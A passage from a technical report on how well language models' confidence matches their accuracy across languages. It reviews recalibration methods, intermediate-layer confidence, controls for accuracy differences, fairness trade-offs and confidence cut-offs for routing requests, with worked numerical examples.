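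Smoothing didn't always help. Mistral-7B trained on Alpaca had an ECE of 14.4 points in Amharic without smoothing, 20.4 with a rate of 0.1 and 32.1 with a rate of 0.2. Its accuracy stayed at about 25%, so the increase in ECE must have come from its confidence. On MMLU-ProX, smoothing raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B trained on OpenHermes from 25.9% to 35.0%, which makes it hard to isolate the effect on calibration there.

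Temperature scaling can't change accuracy, because it leaves the top answer on top. Ahuja and colleagues compared it with label smoothing on XLM-R. The values are average ECE outside English, in points:

| Method | Data used | XNLI | XCOPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | English | 13.3 | 20.1 |
| Temperature scaling | English | 6.7 | 16.0 |
| Label smoothing | English | 6.9 | 5.5 |
| Both | English | 4.9 | 4.5 |
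| Both, with a temperature for each language | English and target language | 4.1 | 4.1 |

On XNLI, a temperature chosen on English data halved the expected calibration error (ECE) in the other languages. This works only if the model is miscalibrated in the same direction in English and the other languages. With label smoothing, giving each language its own temperature brought little further improvement.

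They also trained on a few examples in the target language, which reduced mBERT's ECE on XNLI from 12.3 points to 3.1. This often raised accuracy too, but it lowered accuracy on XCOPA, where they had only 100 examples per language. They recommend fitting only a temperature when there is so little data, since fitting a single number is less likely to overfit.

Yang and colleagues got similar results for question answering. A temperature fitted to English questions reduced mBERT's average ECE on XQuAD from 16.4 points to 6.3, but English ECE barely changed, from 6.8 to 6.7. Since the correction changed the English confidences too, the model probably went from overconfident to underconfident in English, and ECE doesn't distinguish between the two. The journal version, *On Calibration of Multilingual Question Answering LLMs* (Yang, Dan and colleagues, 2026), recommends adding a small set of cheaply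 translated examples during training or recalibration.

When the confidence gap varies a lot between languages, as LLaMA3's did on MMMLU, each language needs its own correction.

### Confidence from intermediate layers

A language model processes text through a stack of layers and normally computes its token probabilities from the last one. Zhou and colleagues also computed them from earlier layers. They kept the model's final answer, so accuracy did not change, but measured confidence as the probability of that answer computed from an earlier layer.

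In English, LLaMA3's ECE fell from layer to layer through the last of its 32 layers. In many other languages, it was lowest somewhere between layer 24 and the last layer, then rose again. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the middle layers represent meaning in a way that languages share, and that English-focused training reshapes the final layer at the expense of other languages. The pattern fits this explanation, but they didn't test the cause directly.

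They compared three ways of using the earlier layers. The first takes the single layer with the lowest average ECE. The second averages all layers that beat the final one. The third, LACE, does this separately for each language. LACE reduced ECE on MMMLU from 22.4 points to 6.0 for LLaMA3 and from 24.4 to 11.4 for Aya. Because of the doubts about these ECE values, the Brier score and AUROC are safer guides:

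| Source of confidence | LLaMA3 8B: Brier | LLaMA3 8B: AUROC | Aya: Brier | Aya: AUROC | LLaMA-3.1 70B: Brier | LLaMA-3.1 70B: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final layer | 0.230 | 0.64 | 0.305 | 0.68 | 0.221 | 0.65 |
| Best single layer | 0.228 | 0.71 | 0.271 | 0.67 | 0.161 | 0.85 |
| Average of better layers | 0.202 | 0.74 | 0.238 | 0.69 | 0.164 | 0.79 |
| LACE | 0.205 | 0.73 | 0.227 | 0.68 | 0.158 | 0.79 |

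Accuracy is fixed, so the uncertainty term is too, and any improvement in the Brier score comes from better calibration or discrimination. For Aya, AUROC hardly changes, which suggests that nearly all the gain is in calibration. For the two LLaMA models, AUROC rises considerably, so the earlier layers improve discrimination as well as correcting the level of confidence.

Part of the LLaMA result may have a simpler explanation. The method takes probabilities over the whole vocabulary, so normalising the final layer's probabilities over the four answer letters might produce some of the same gain. Comparing the layers after that normalisation would show whether it does.

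LACE also has an advantage in the comparison with temperature scaling because its recalibrated version fits a separate correction for each language, while the final layer gets one correction for all of them. A fairer test would also recalibrate the final layer separately for each language, as Ahuja and colleagues did with XLM-R.

Choosing layers for each language requires labelled answers, and Zhou and colleagues used 1,000 per language. With 500 they would have chosen nearly the same layers (an average overlap of 0.88 out of 1), but with 100 the overlap was only 0.51. Identifying the language correctly matters less, since ECE rose by less than 1 point when they gave 20% of the questions a wrong language label.

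On MGSM, LACE reduced average ECE outside English from 38.4 points to 19.3 when Zhou and colleagues chose layers on one part of the data and tested on another. In English, ECE rose from 14.8 points to 18.1. On MKQA, ECE fell less outside English, from 25.7 points to 21.1, and rose in English from 15.5 to 18.2. The ECE of one confidence measure on MGSM in Bengali fell from 66.0 points at the final layer to 1.6 at layer 23, but this can easily overstate the improvement because layer 23 was chosen as the best of all the layers using the same 100 problems on which its ECE was measured.

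### Larger and newer models

These studies mostly cover open models with 14 billion parameters or fewer. The largest model is LLaMA-3.1 70B, and none is among the leading models of 2026. Madrid-García and colleagues tested GPT-6 Luna more recently, but only in Spanish and English. The model was equally accurate in both, so the test can't show what happens to confidence in a language where such a model is much less accurate.

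## Comparing calibration when accuracies differ

Most published comparisons set English against languages in which the model is less accurate. In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, Yang and colleagues argue that comparing models' calibration is unfair unless the comparison controls for accuracy. The same argument would apply to comparing languages.

### The argument

In the simplest case, a model gives every answer the same confidence q. When q is above the model's accuracy a, its ECE is q − a. If two such models have the same q, the more accurate one therefore has the lower ECE.

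An appendix extends this to confidence that varies. Suppose two models have the same distribution of confidence on right answers, with mean μ₁, and the same distribution on wrong answers, with mean μ₀. They differ only in accuracy. If both are overconfident in every bin, ECE equals mean confidence minus accuracy:

ECE = aμ₁ + (1 − a)μ₀ − a = μ₀ − a(1 − μ₁ + μ₀).

The bracket is never negative, so higher accuracy alone can't raise ECE. With mean confidence of 90% on right answers and 70% on wrong ones, each extra point of accuracy lowers ECE by 0.8 points. Yang and colleagues call this a limit case and don't claim that real models differ only in accuracy.

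### Three ways to control for accuracy

They propose three controls:

1. **Keep questions with the same outcome.** Drop every question that one model got right and the other got wrong, then compute ECE on the rest. Both models have the same accuracy on these questions.
2. **Reweight the answers.** Give the more accurate model's right answers less weight and its wrong answers more, until its weighted accuracy matches the other model's. If the accuracies are a₁ and a₂, with a₁ higher, each right answer gets a weight of a₂/a₁ and each wrong one (1 − a₂)/(1 − a₁). Then compute ECE with these weights instead of counts.
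3. **Score a shared set of answers.** For each question, pool the answers from both models and have each model give its confidence in every answer in the pool. Both models then judge the same mix of right and wrong answers.

A comparison of languages would use one model's answers in English and Swahili instead of answers from two models. Keeping only questions with the same outcome in both languages would require a parallel test set. Reweighting would need only the accuracy in each language, though questions of unequal difficulty would still distort the comparison. Using shared answers would require translating the model's answers from each language into the other, and a bad translation could change the model's confidence. Multiple-choice tests avoid this translation because the options already exist in both languages.

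### How often the rankings reversed

Yang and colleagues tested eight pairs of model configurations on five English question sets of 198 to 2,841 questions each. Three pairs compared models of different sizes, such as Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The other five compared the same model with more and less reasoning before it answered. They measured confidence as a number the model stated, as P(True), or as the share of ten replies that matched the first one.

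Over the 40 combinations of pair and question set, the differences in accuracy and in uncontrolled ECE had a correlation of −0.67 (95% interval −0.81 to −0.45). The further ahead a model was in accuracy, the lower its ECE tended to be compared with its partner's. This is what the argument predicts, but it would also happen if the weaker models really were more overconfident. The 40 points also share models and questions, so the interval may be too narrow.

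A ranking reverses when the model with the better ECE or Brier score before the control has the worse score after it. Rankings reversed in 265 of 720 comparisons (37%). The rate varied with the metric, the control and the source of confidence, from 0% to 53% for pairs that differed in size and up to 65% for pairs that differed in reasoning. When Yang and colleagues resampled the questions, 122 of the 265 reversals persisted in at least 95% of the resamples.

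Reversals were noticeably more common when the accuracies differed by more than 10 points. Accuracy gaps between languages are often larger than that. For example, LLaMA3's accuracy on MMMLU was on average 20 points lower in other languages than in English. The same controls would probably reverse many rankings of languages, too.

Some of the published values don't fit the method. When confidence is measured by agreement between replies, the results for Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.1 70B on two small question sets are identical to the last digit before and after reweighting. Reweighting was supposed to lower their accuracy by 13 to 21 points, which should have changed both ECE and the Brier score. The exact reversal rates are therefore somewhat uncertain.

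### Reweighting a calibrated model

Reweighting answers by correctness changes the share of correct answers at each confidence level, so it can make a calibrated model look miscalibrated.

To see this, take the confidences from the running example but make the model perfectly calibrated in both languages. Its accuracy is then 81% in A and 64% in B. To bring A down to 64%, each right answer gets a weight of 0.64/0.81 = 0.790 and each wrong one 0.36/0.19 = 1.895:

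| Confidence | Right | Wrong | Right, reweighted | Wrong, reweighted | Accuracy after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 570 | 30 | 450.4 | 56.8 | 88.8% |
| 0.75 | 150 | 50 | 118.5 | 94.7 | 55.6% |
| 0.45 | 90 | 110 | 71.1 | 208.4 | 25.4% |
| All | 810 | 190 | 640 | 360 | 64.0% |

The three bins now hold 50.7%, 21.3% and 28.0% of the weight, so ECE is

0.507 × 6.2 + 0.213 × 19.4 + 0.280 × 19.6 = 12.8 points.

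A's ECE has risen from 0 to 12.8 points, while B's is still 0 because its answers keep their original weights. A reader would conclude that the model is much better calibrated in B, although its confidence is exactly right in both languages.

Raising B to 81% accuracy instead reverses the conclusion. Its right answers get a weight of 1.266 and its wrong ones 0.528. The model looks underconfident in B, with an ECE of 14.0 points, while A stays at 0. So the choice of target accuracy alone determines which language looks better calibrated. Yang and colleagues lower the more accurate model to the other's level, which puts a calibrated model at a disadvantage whenever it is the more accurate of the two.

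Keeping only questions with the same outcome in both languages has a similar effect. Suppose that whenever the model gets a question right in B, it also gets it right in A. That leaves 640 questions it gets right in both languages and 190 it gets wrong in both, so its accuracy on the remaining questions is 77.1%. The model got the 170 dropped questions right in A and wrong in B. If their confidences were typical of right answers in A and wrong answers in B, the model would now look overconfident by about 3 points in A and underconfident by about 11 in B.

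Here the two controls give opposite answers about which language is better calibrated, although there is no difference. In their tests, Yang and colleagues found that the controls agreed 79% of the time on whether the ECE ranking reversed, and treat such agreement as a sign that a conclusion is stable. But both controls select or weight answers by correctness, so they could also share an error.

The same effect could explain some of the published reversals. On MMLU-Pro, with agreement between replies used as the measure of confidence, Llama 3.1 70B had an ECE of 5.0 points and the 8B model had 6.8. Reweighting lowered the 70B model's accuracy from 57.6% to 31.6% and raised its ECE to 15.8 points, while the 8B model's ECE stayed at about 6.7.

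For comparison, reweighting would raise a perfectly calibrated model's ECE from 0 to

fall in accuracy × Brier score / (a(1 − a)),

where a is its accuracy before reweighting. In language A, this gives 17 × 0.1155 / 0.1539 = 12.8 points, as before. A calibrated model with the 70B model's accuracy and its Brier score of 0.131 would end up at 26 × 0.131 / 0.244, or about 14 points. It too would have lost to the 8B model. This reversal is therefore not evidence that the larger model is worse calibrated.

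### Is accuracy a confounder?

In a second appendix, Yang and colleagues justify reweighting by analogy with causal inference. In a medical study, a confounder such as age can affect both who gets a treatment and how well they recover. Researchers can reweight the patients so that the treated and untreated groups have the same mix of ages. In the analogy, the model is the treatment, the error in its confidence is the outcome, and the correctness of its answers is the confounder.

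Correctness is a consequence of the "treatment", because the language influences whether the answer is correct. A confounder would have to influence which model or language a researcher tests, and correctness doesn't. Question difficulty would be a better example of a confounder, and a parallel test set already controls for it. The paper describes some of the calibration gains from reasoning as "mediated by improved answer accuracy", and mediation is different from confounding.

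The appendix also assumes that confidence on right answers, and on wrong answers, is comparable at different levels of accuracy. This fails for a model whose confidence falls with its accuracy. In the calibrated example, mean confidence falls from 85.7% in A to 70.4% in B on right answers, and from 60.8% to 52.6% on wrong answers. The model stays calibrated in B because its confidence is lower there, which the assumption rules out.

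Neither appendix resolves the objection that reweighting changes how often answers are right at each confidence. For the example, the first appendix's formula gives (0.81 − 0.64) × (1 − 0.857 + 0.608), or 12.8 points. This would be the difference in ECE between A and a language with 64% accuracy in which the model was as confident on right answers, and as confident on wrong ones, as it is in A. But the model would be overconfident in that language, so the higher ECE would be correct.

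The argument is stronger for the Brier score, whose uncertainty term depends on accuracy even in a calibrated model. The score is 0.116 in A and 0.190 in B. Reweighting A to 64% accuracy raises its score to 0.177, which removes most of the difference. Yang and colleagues are also right that a lower ECE doesn't show that a model is better at recognising its own mistakes.

### Two questions about confidence

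The dispute combines two questions. One is whether the model is calibrated in each language, so that users can take its confidence at face value. The other is whether the model is equally confident in both languages when it is right, and equally confident in both when it is wrong. When accuracies differ, both can be true only if the model's confidence is always 100% on right answers and 0% on wrong ones.

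*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves this for scores that estimate, for example, how likely defendants are to be arrested again. It compares groups of people with different rearrest rates. In this report, the groups are languages and the rate is accuracy.

The proof needs only averages. Let y be mean confidence on right answers and x mean confidence on wrong ones. In a calibrated language, mean confidence equals accuracy:

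ay + (1 − a)x = a.

Rearranging gives (1 − a)x = a(1 − y), or

x / (1 − y) = a / (1 − a).

If x and y are the same in both languages, the left side is the same too, so the accuracies must be equal. The only exception is x = 0 and y = 1, where the left side is undefined. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that if all the conditions nearly hold, either the rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

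A cut-off shows the practical difference. Suppose a user of the calibrated model accepts answers with a confidence of at least 0.75:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted answers | 800 | 500 |
| Wrong answers among those accepted | 80 (10%) | 85 (17%) |
| Share of all wrong answers that are accepted | 42% | 24% |
| Share of all right answers that are accepted | 89% | 65% |

The cut-off catches more of the wrong answers in B but also rejects more of the right ones. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) shows the same pattern at every common cut-off in a computed example with rates of 50% and 30%. The accepted answers in B are less accurate because more of them have a confidence of 0.75 instead of 0.95. Neither this nor the difference in rejections is a calibration fault.

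Someone could make mean confidence on wrong answers equal in the two languages without losing calibration, but only by discarding information. *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) describes a method that randomly replaces some of a classifier's predictions with the overall rate. Replacing about 72% of the confidences in B with its accuracy, 0.64, would raise the mean on wrong answers from 52.6% to 60.8%, the same as in A. The model would still be calibrated in B, but mean confidence on right answers would fall from 70.4% to 65.8%, further from A's 85.7%, and confidence would separate right from wrong answers less well.

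Good calibration also doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, took an image classifier with 85.1% accuracy and replaced all its confidences with a single value, its mean accuracy on separate images. ECE fell from 9.4 points to 0.2, compared with 2.6 for temperature scaling, and accuracy stayed the same, but log loss more than doubled. They recommend always reporting log loss or the Brier score alongside ECE, since a table with only ECE and accuracy would make the constant confidence look like the best method.

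### Choosing a comparison

Which comparison to use depends on the question:

| Question | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Can users take confidence at face value in each language? | ECE and the confidence gap, with no adjustment for accuracy |
| Is the same confidence equally reliable in both languages? | Accuracy at each confidence level, or ECE with the same bin weights in both |
| Does the model give right answers the same confidence in both languages, and wrong answers too? | Mean confidence on right and on wrong answers, shown separately |
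| Does the model judge the same answers equally well in both languages? | Calibration and discrimination on a shared set of answers |

Using the same bin weights for both languages controls for how often the model gives each level of confidence without changing the accuracy at that level. In the running example, ECE is 4 points in A and B with any weights. In language F, where the model was overconfident by 20 points at 0.95, ECE is 7 points with F's own weights but 0.6 × 20 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.2 × 3 = 13.6 with A's. The 7 points are the average error over the answers users get in F, which would rise to 13.6 if the model gave each level of confidence as often in F as in A. This comparison requires enough answers at each level in both languages.

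Moskvichev and Sejdinovic (2025), in *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So*, developed a bin-free measure for the same purpose. In a simulation, they kept a miscalibrated model and the true probabilities fixed and changed only how common different inputs were. ECE varied considerably, but their measure stayed roughly constant. They tested it on simulated data and image classifiers, so it would still need testing on language models.

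Minderer and colleagues used an older method to control for accuracy. They fitted a straight line to predict each image classifier's Brier score from its error rate, then compared how far the classifiers fell above or below the line. With many languages, the same method would show which ones have a better or worse Brier score than their accuracy predicts. But if calibration steadily worsens as accuracy falls, the fitted line already includes that trend, so the comparison won't show it.

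Mean confidence, computed separately for right and wrong answers, gives the information Yang and colleagues want without reweighting. The questions the model got wrong in both languages are especially useful, because the question and the outcome are the same in each. If mean confidence on them is 60% in both English and Swahili, Swahili users get no more warning of those errors than English users do. But calibration doesn't require confidence on these questions to be equal across the two languages, or to be higher in either one.

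Scoring a shared set of answers avoids the conflict that Kleinberg and colleagues identified, because the share of right answers is the same in both languages. The model can then be calibrated in both languages and also have the same average confidence in right answers across the two, and likewise for wrong answers. But this tests how well the model judges answers it is given, including answers it would never have produced in that language. A model may also favour its own answers. Yang and colleagues therefore use this control as a diagnostic, not as a replacement for measuring calibration on the model's own answers.

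## What it means for a model to know that it is less sure in one language

A model whose confidence is lower in Swahili than in English may seem to know that it is less reliable in Swahili. That description covers at least four claims, and each needs different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Average confidence falls with accuracy from one language to another. | Accuracy and mean confidence in each language |
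| Confidence separates right answers from wrong ones within the weaker language. | AUROC in that language, or a Brier score clearly better than a constant confidence would get |
| On the same question, confidence falls most where translation turns a right answer into a wrong one. | The model's answer and confidence for each question in both languages |
| The model can report the difference, or a system built on it can act on it. | Stated confidence, refusals or hand-offs, with the error rate in each language |

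Evidence for one of these claims may not support another. For example, the first claim could be true of a model that always gave 61% confidence in English and 32% in Swahili, but the second could not.

### LLaMA3 in English, Swahili and German

Zhou and colleagues report these results for LLaMA3 on MMMLU. The last column is the uncertainty term, a(1 − a), which is the Brier score the model would get if it gave every answer the same confidence, equal to its accuracy a.

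| | Accuracy | Mean confidence | On right answers | On wrong answers | AUROC | Brier score | Brier score of a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61.2% | 58.8% | 68.0% | 44.2% | 0.80 | 0.1763 | 0.2375 |
| Swahili | 32.2% | 31.5% | 34.2% | 30.3% | 0.61 | 0.2145 | 0.2183 |
| German | 44.4% | 33.8% | 37.1% | 31.2% | 0.65 | 0.2492 | 0.2469 |

From English to Swahili, mean confidence fell by 27.3 points, nearly as much as accuracy, which fell by 29.0.

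Within Swahili, however, confidence gives little indication of which answers are right. It averaged only 3.9 points higher on right answers than on wrong ones, compared with 23.8 points in English. The Swahili Brier score is less than 2% better than the constant's, compared with 26% better for English. The Swahili improvement is 0.004, with a margin of error of about 0.007, so it could be due to chance. The Swahili AUROC is 0.61, with a margin of about 0.04, so confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones a little better than guessing.

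Poor calibration could in principle be hiding useful information in the Swahili values. The table is enough to check this. If V is the variance of confidence, and y and x are its means on right and wrong answers, then

Brier = a(1 − a) + (confidence gap)² + V − 2a(1 − a)(y − x).

Solving for V gives a standard deviation of about 11 points in Swahili and 23 in English. The best correction that only shifts and stretches the confidence values would beat the constant by a share of

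a(1 − a)(y − x)² / V,

which is about 2.5% in Swahili and 26% in English. So a simple recalibration would barely help in Swahili, where the main problem is weak discrimination.

In German, confidence fell further than accuracy, which left the model underconfident by 10.6 points. Its Brier score is slightly worse than the constant's. Adding 10.6 points to every German confidence would improve the score by 0.106², or 0.011, making it about 4% better than the constant's. The German values therefore contain a little more information than the Swahili ones, but they score better than the constant only once corrected.

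Across all 15 languages, accuracy and mean confidence have a correlation of 0.84 (0.82 without Chinese, where the score is suspect), but there are clear exceptions. Mean confidence in Bengali was 34.6%, slightly higher than in German, although accuracy was 9 points lower. The result also depends on how confidence is measured, since LLaMA3's mean token probability on maths problems apparently stayed near 85% in every language.

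### The same question in two languages

A model can have an AUROC above 0.5 in Swahili even if its confidence doesn't respond to problems specific to Swahili, because some questions are hard in any language. Suppose a model's Swahili confidence is always its English confidence minus 25 points. Hard questions then get lower confidence in both languages, which separates some right Swahili answers from wrong ones. But the Swahili values contain no information about which questions the model fails only in Swahili, perhaps because it doesn't know a particular word.

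A parallel test set makes it possible to look at those questions directly:

1. Take the questions that the model answered correctly in English.
2. Group them by English confidence.
3. Within each group, compare the fall in confidence on questions it also got right in Swahili with the fall on questions it got wrong in Swahili.

The grouping is necessary because questions that the model gets right in both languages are usually easier. The model tends to be more confident on them in English, so its confidence has more room to drop in the other language.

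For example, suppose a model answers 200 questions correctly in English, each with 0.90 confidence, and gets half of them right in Swahili. Here are two ways its Swahili confidence could fall:

| | Confidence on the 100 right in Swahili | Confidence on the 100 wrong in Swahili | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal fall on every question | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Larger fall on the lost questions | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

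Mean confidence is 5 points above accuracy in both rows, so the averages can't distinguish them. But only the second row shows lower confidence on the answers that translation made wrong, which gives the user a warning about them.

Two controls would make the result easier to interpret. The first is to remove faulty translations, since they create apparent errors. The second is to run the same comparison on English paraphrases, because rewording can change confidence even within one language. *Factual confidence of LLMs* reports that models' confidence is often unstable across inputs with the same meaning. This comparison would show how much of the effect comes from rewording alone.

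Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, measured one half of this comparison. They sent 1,000 voice assistant requests, each in 51 languages, to three services (GPT-6 Luna, Microsoft-Decision-1 and Perplexity Decider) that choose among 59 possible intents and return a probability for each. GPT-6 Luna correctly classified a request for the time in English, Swahili and Javanese, but with confidences of 0.98, 0.52 and 0.30.

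When a service got a request right in both English and another language, its confidence was more likely to reach 0.9 in English, by an average of 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points across the 50 other languages. Confidence therefore falls even when the translated request is still answered correctly. To show that it falls more when translation makes the answer wrong, a researcher would have to find a larger drop on requests that a service gets right only in English.

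Within Swahili, GPT-6 Luna's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones much better than LLaMA3's did on exam questions. About 51% of GPT-6 Luna's right answers had a confidence of at least 0.9, and the published rates imply that only about 6% of its wrong answers did. But GPT-6 Luna was classifying short requests, which is easier than answering the exam questions in MMMLU, so the difference isn't only due to the model.

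### A probe trained on French

Researchers can also look for signs of an error inside the model. Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026), in *Shared Doubt*, trained a probe, which is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. Theirs predicts whether the model's answer is correct. It takes a weighted average h̄ of the activations in all layers at one token and computes

confidence = σ(v · h̄ + b),

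where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training sets the layer weights, the vector v and the number b.

The probe was trained only on French questions, then used without further training in English, Spanish, Polish, Russian and Japanese. The models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, wrote short answers to MKQA questions and to MMLU questions with the answer options removed. A GPT-4.1 model graded the answers. Native speakers checked a sample in each language, and the grader agreed with them 90.3% of the time. The grader was least accurate in Japanese, where most of its errors were right answers marked wrong.

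The table shows Qwen3's results on MKQA, with the probe reading the last token of the answer. The "own" columns give approximate values for a probe trained on the language in question.

| Language | Accuracy | AUROC: French probe | AUROC: own | ECE: French probe | ECE: own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 18% | 0.82 | 0.82 | 12 | 12 |
| Spanish | 18% | 0.82 | 0.83 | 20 | 11 |
| Polish | 16% | 0.73 | 0.82 | 24 | 11 |
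| English | 26% | 0.70 | 0.78 | 22 | 13 |

The French probe separated right answers from wrong ones in every language in the table, and in Spanish it did so about as well as a probe trained on Spanish. Its calibration transferred less well, and ECE rose from 12 points in French to between 20 and 24 in the other languages. Kyriakou and colleagues found that discrimination broadly declined with distance from the training language, while calibration changed less regularly. They suggest that calibration depends more on the model's accuracy in the new language. If so, a small set of graded answers in that language could correct the probe's level of confidence, but not how it ranks the answers.

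The probe relied mostly on the middle layers, where Zhou and colleagues also found better-calibrated confidence. The model therefore represents part of the difference between right and wrong answers similarly in several languages. But the experiment shows only that a researcher with access to the activations can extract this information. The model may not use it when it chooses an answer or states a confidence. *Factual confidence of LLMs* rates trained probes as the most reliable of the estimators it compares, but notes that they need access to the model's weights and training data.

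### Estimating competence without an answer key

Most languages have no exam with an answer key, so inferring a model's accuracy from its uncertainty alone would be useful. Galyukshev and Alimova (2026), in *Processing Inconsistency Predicts Language Competence*, tried this with 11 models and 14 combinations of language and script. Twelve of the combinations were Turkic, such as Kazakh in Cyrillic and in Latin letters, and the other two were English and Russian.

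The model wrote a one-sentence answer to each question, and they measured the answer's average entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. They then compared two summaries for each model and language: the mean entropy over all questions and its standard deviation across questions. They expected entropy to vary more in a language the model is weak in, because some questions would be easy for it and others hard.

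Across 154 pairs of model and language, accuracy, measured with a different prompt, had a correlation of −0.49 with mean entropy and −0.54 with the standard deviation of entropy. The standard deviation was the better predictor in all five model families, but the difference was statistically significant only in Gemma 3 (absolute correlations of 0.66 for the standard deviation and 0.32 for the mean).

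Galyukshev and Alimova predicted a model's accuracy in each language from the other 13. Their best prediction used the standard deviation of entropy, the model's score in English and Russian, and a measure of how well its tokenizer covers the language. It explained 75% of the variance, with an average error of 7.7 points. Using only the model's average accuracy in the other languages explained 44%.

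However, leaving entropy out of the combination only lowered the 75% to 73%, so nearly all the success came from the tokenizer statistics and the known scores. The tokenizer is a separate program, so its statistics can help an observer predict accuracy but aren't evidence of what the model knows about itself. The correlation with mean entropy is more relevant. It supports the claim that models tend to be less certain in languages where they are less accurate, but at −0.49 it is only moderate, and part of it reflects differences between models.

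LLaMA3's confidence on MMMLU varied about half as much in Swahili as in English, the opposite of what Galyukshev and Alimova expected for entropy. The finding and the expectation can both be right, because the first concerns the probability of an answer letter and the second concerns the wording of a sentence. Anyone who uses variability as a sign of competence therefore needs to check that it works for their source of confidence.

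### Reporting confidence and reasoning in English

A model's stated confidence may not reflect the information about its errors that its replies contain. In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) found that DeepSeek R1-32B, a reasoning model, was regularly overconfident when it answered first and then stated its confidence. On the same questions, a measure of how much the meaning varied across many sampled replies stayed reliable. Forcing the model to reason at length before its final answer made its stated confidence much more reliable. Podolak and Verma suggest that long reasoning lets the model explore several possible answers, much as repeated sampling does.

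The reliability of uncertainty estimates also depends on the language a model reasons in. *Estimating Uncertainty from Reasoning* compared nine ways of measuring uncertainty in 22 languages, using two human-curated question sets. Asking models to reason in English about questions in their original language substantially improved the estimates for low-resource languages (those with little text available) and closed the gap with high-resource ones. The study concludes that models largely understand questions in low-resource languages, but their confidence becomes unreliable when they have to write in those languages.

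This is good evidence that poor confidence estimates in a language aren't always due to missing knowledge. But reasoning in English can also change the answers, so the estimates before and after the switch to English may concern different errors. Researchers could test this by keeping the model's Swahili answers fixed and having it assess them once in Swahili and once in English. If the English assessments still separated right answers from wrong ones better, the improvement couldn't come from different answers.

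A model's own certainty can also guide its reasoning in another language. *Improving reasoning at inference time via uncertainty minimisation* (2026) tests a method that picks reasoning steps by how certain the model is. On 100 maths problems translated into Danish, models did substantially worse than in English, but the method improved their accuracy by a similar proportion in both languages. The test was small and covered only Danish, a language for which a lot of text exists.

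Methods that work in English may need changes to work in other languages. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2024) applied English-based methods for teaching models to abstain, or decline questions they lack the knowledge to answer. Performance differed by up to 20.5% between high- and low-resource languages.

### One cut-off for 51 languages

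A system can act on confidence even if the model never mentions it. In the study by Yao and colleagues, the rule was to handle a request automatically if confidence reached 0.9 and to pass it to a person otherwise. GPT-6 Luna's results show who is affected when one cut-off applies to every language:

| | English | Swahili | Javanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests handled automatically | 59% | 36% | 27% |
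| Errors among those handled | 5.1% | 5.8% | 8.1% |

At this cut-off, the main disadvantage for Swahili speakers is delay. The system passed 32% of Swahili requests to a person even though the model had classified them correctly, compared with 22% in English. All three services handled a smaller share of requests in every other language than in English, and the error rate among handled requests never exceeded 8.2%.

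ECE did not reveal this for GPT-6 Luna. It was within 1.8 points of the English value in each language, and Yao and colleagues detected no difference. As in the earlier example with a cut-off of 0.75, the model's accuracy may fully justify the lower coverage, but Swahili speakers still wait for a person more often.

A lower cut-off can reduce the delay but cause more errors. Yao and colleagues used about half of a separate set of 150 requests per language to choose the lowest cut-off that kept GPT-6 Luna's English error rate within 5%, which was 0.74. On the remaining requests, the system made no errors in English, but its error rate exceeded 5% in 12 of the 51 languages and reached 11% in Albanian. A few of those 12 could be due to chance, because this check used only 67 requests per language. On XNLI, a cut-off of 0.98 chosen in the same way led to error rates above 5% in all 15 languages,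 including English.

Giving each language its own cut-off doesn't remove the difference in coverage. On the 150 requests, the cut-off needed to keep errors within 5% ranged from 0.44 to 0.94, with English at 0.52. When Yao and colleagues fitted a cut-off for each language on half of the 1,000 requests and tested it on the rest, the share of requests that the three services handled was still 17 to 19 points higher in English than in the average other language. Fitting also requires a lot of graded answers. Even with 300 per language, a statistical test that guards against errors above 5% found an acceptable cut-off in only 63% of cases for Microsoft-Decision-1 and 55% for Perplexity Decider. With 500, it found one in only 18% of cases for GPT-6 Luna.

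Translating each request into English before classifying it worked better. On requests a service got right in both languages, the English advantage at 0.9 fell from 8.6–11.7 points to 0.8–1.4 points. The improvement persisted after Yao and colleagues removed translations that exactly matched the original English requests, so recovering the original wording does not fully explain it. When they instead aimed for a 5% error rate in every language, English still led by 7 to 14 points after translation.

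Equal coverage across languages isn't always a good sign. A smaller classifier, trained on examples in all 51 languages, had an English advantage in coverage of only 1.8 points. But it misclassified up to 13.9% of the requests it handled, and Khmer speakers got the most errors.

### Sending difficult questions to a larger model

A system can pass uncertain answers to a larger, more expensive model instead of to a person. Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, tested this in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu with small and large versions of Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2. They measured confidence as the difference between the probabilities of the two most likely options, ranked the questions from all four languages together by confidence, and sent the half with the lowest confidence to the larger model.

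For this purpose, confidence needs to be low on the errors that the larger model will correct. Sending the larger model an input that both models get wrong uses more compute without fixing the error. The table shows how well low confidence identified the errors that the larger model corrected, and how much accuracy improved compared with sending a random half of the inputs.

| Task | AUROC for corrected errors | Improvement over random choice |
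|---|---|---|
| Topic classification (SIB-200) | 0.71 | 2.5 to 5.6 points |
| Reading comprehension (Belebele) | 0.61 | 1.4 to 4.7 points |
| Knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-ProX-Lite) | 0.51 | −1.0 to 1.1 points |

On the knowledge questions, the small models were often confident and wrong. In the top fifth of answers by confidence, 63% were wrong for Qwen3, 77% for Gemma 3 and 86% for Llama 3.2. A larger model could have corrected some of the errors, but the small models' confidence was almost no help in finding them.

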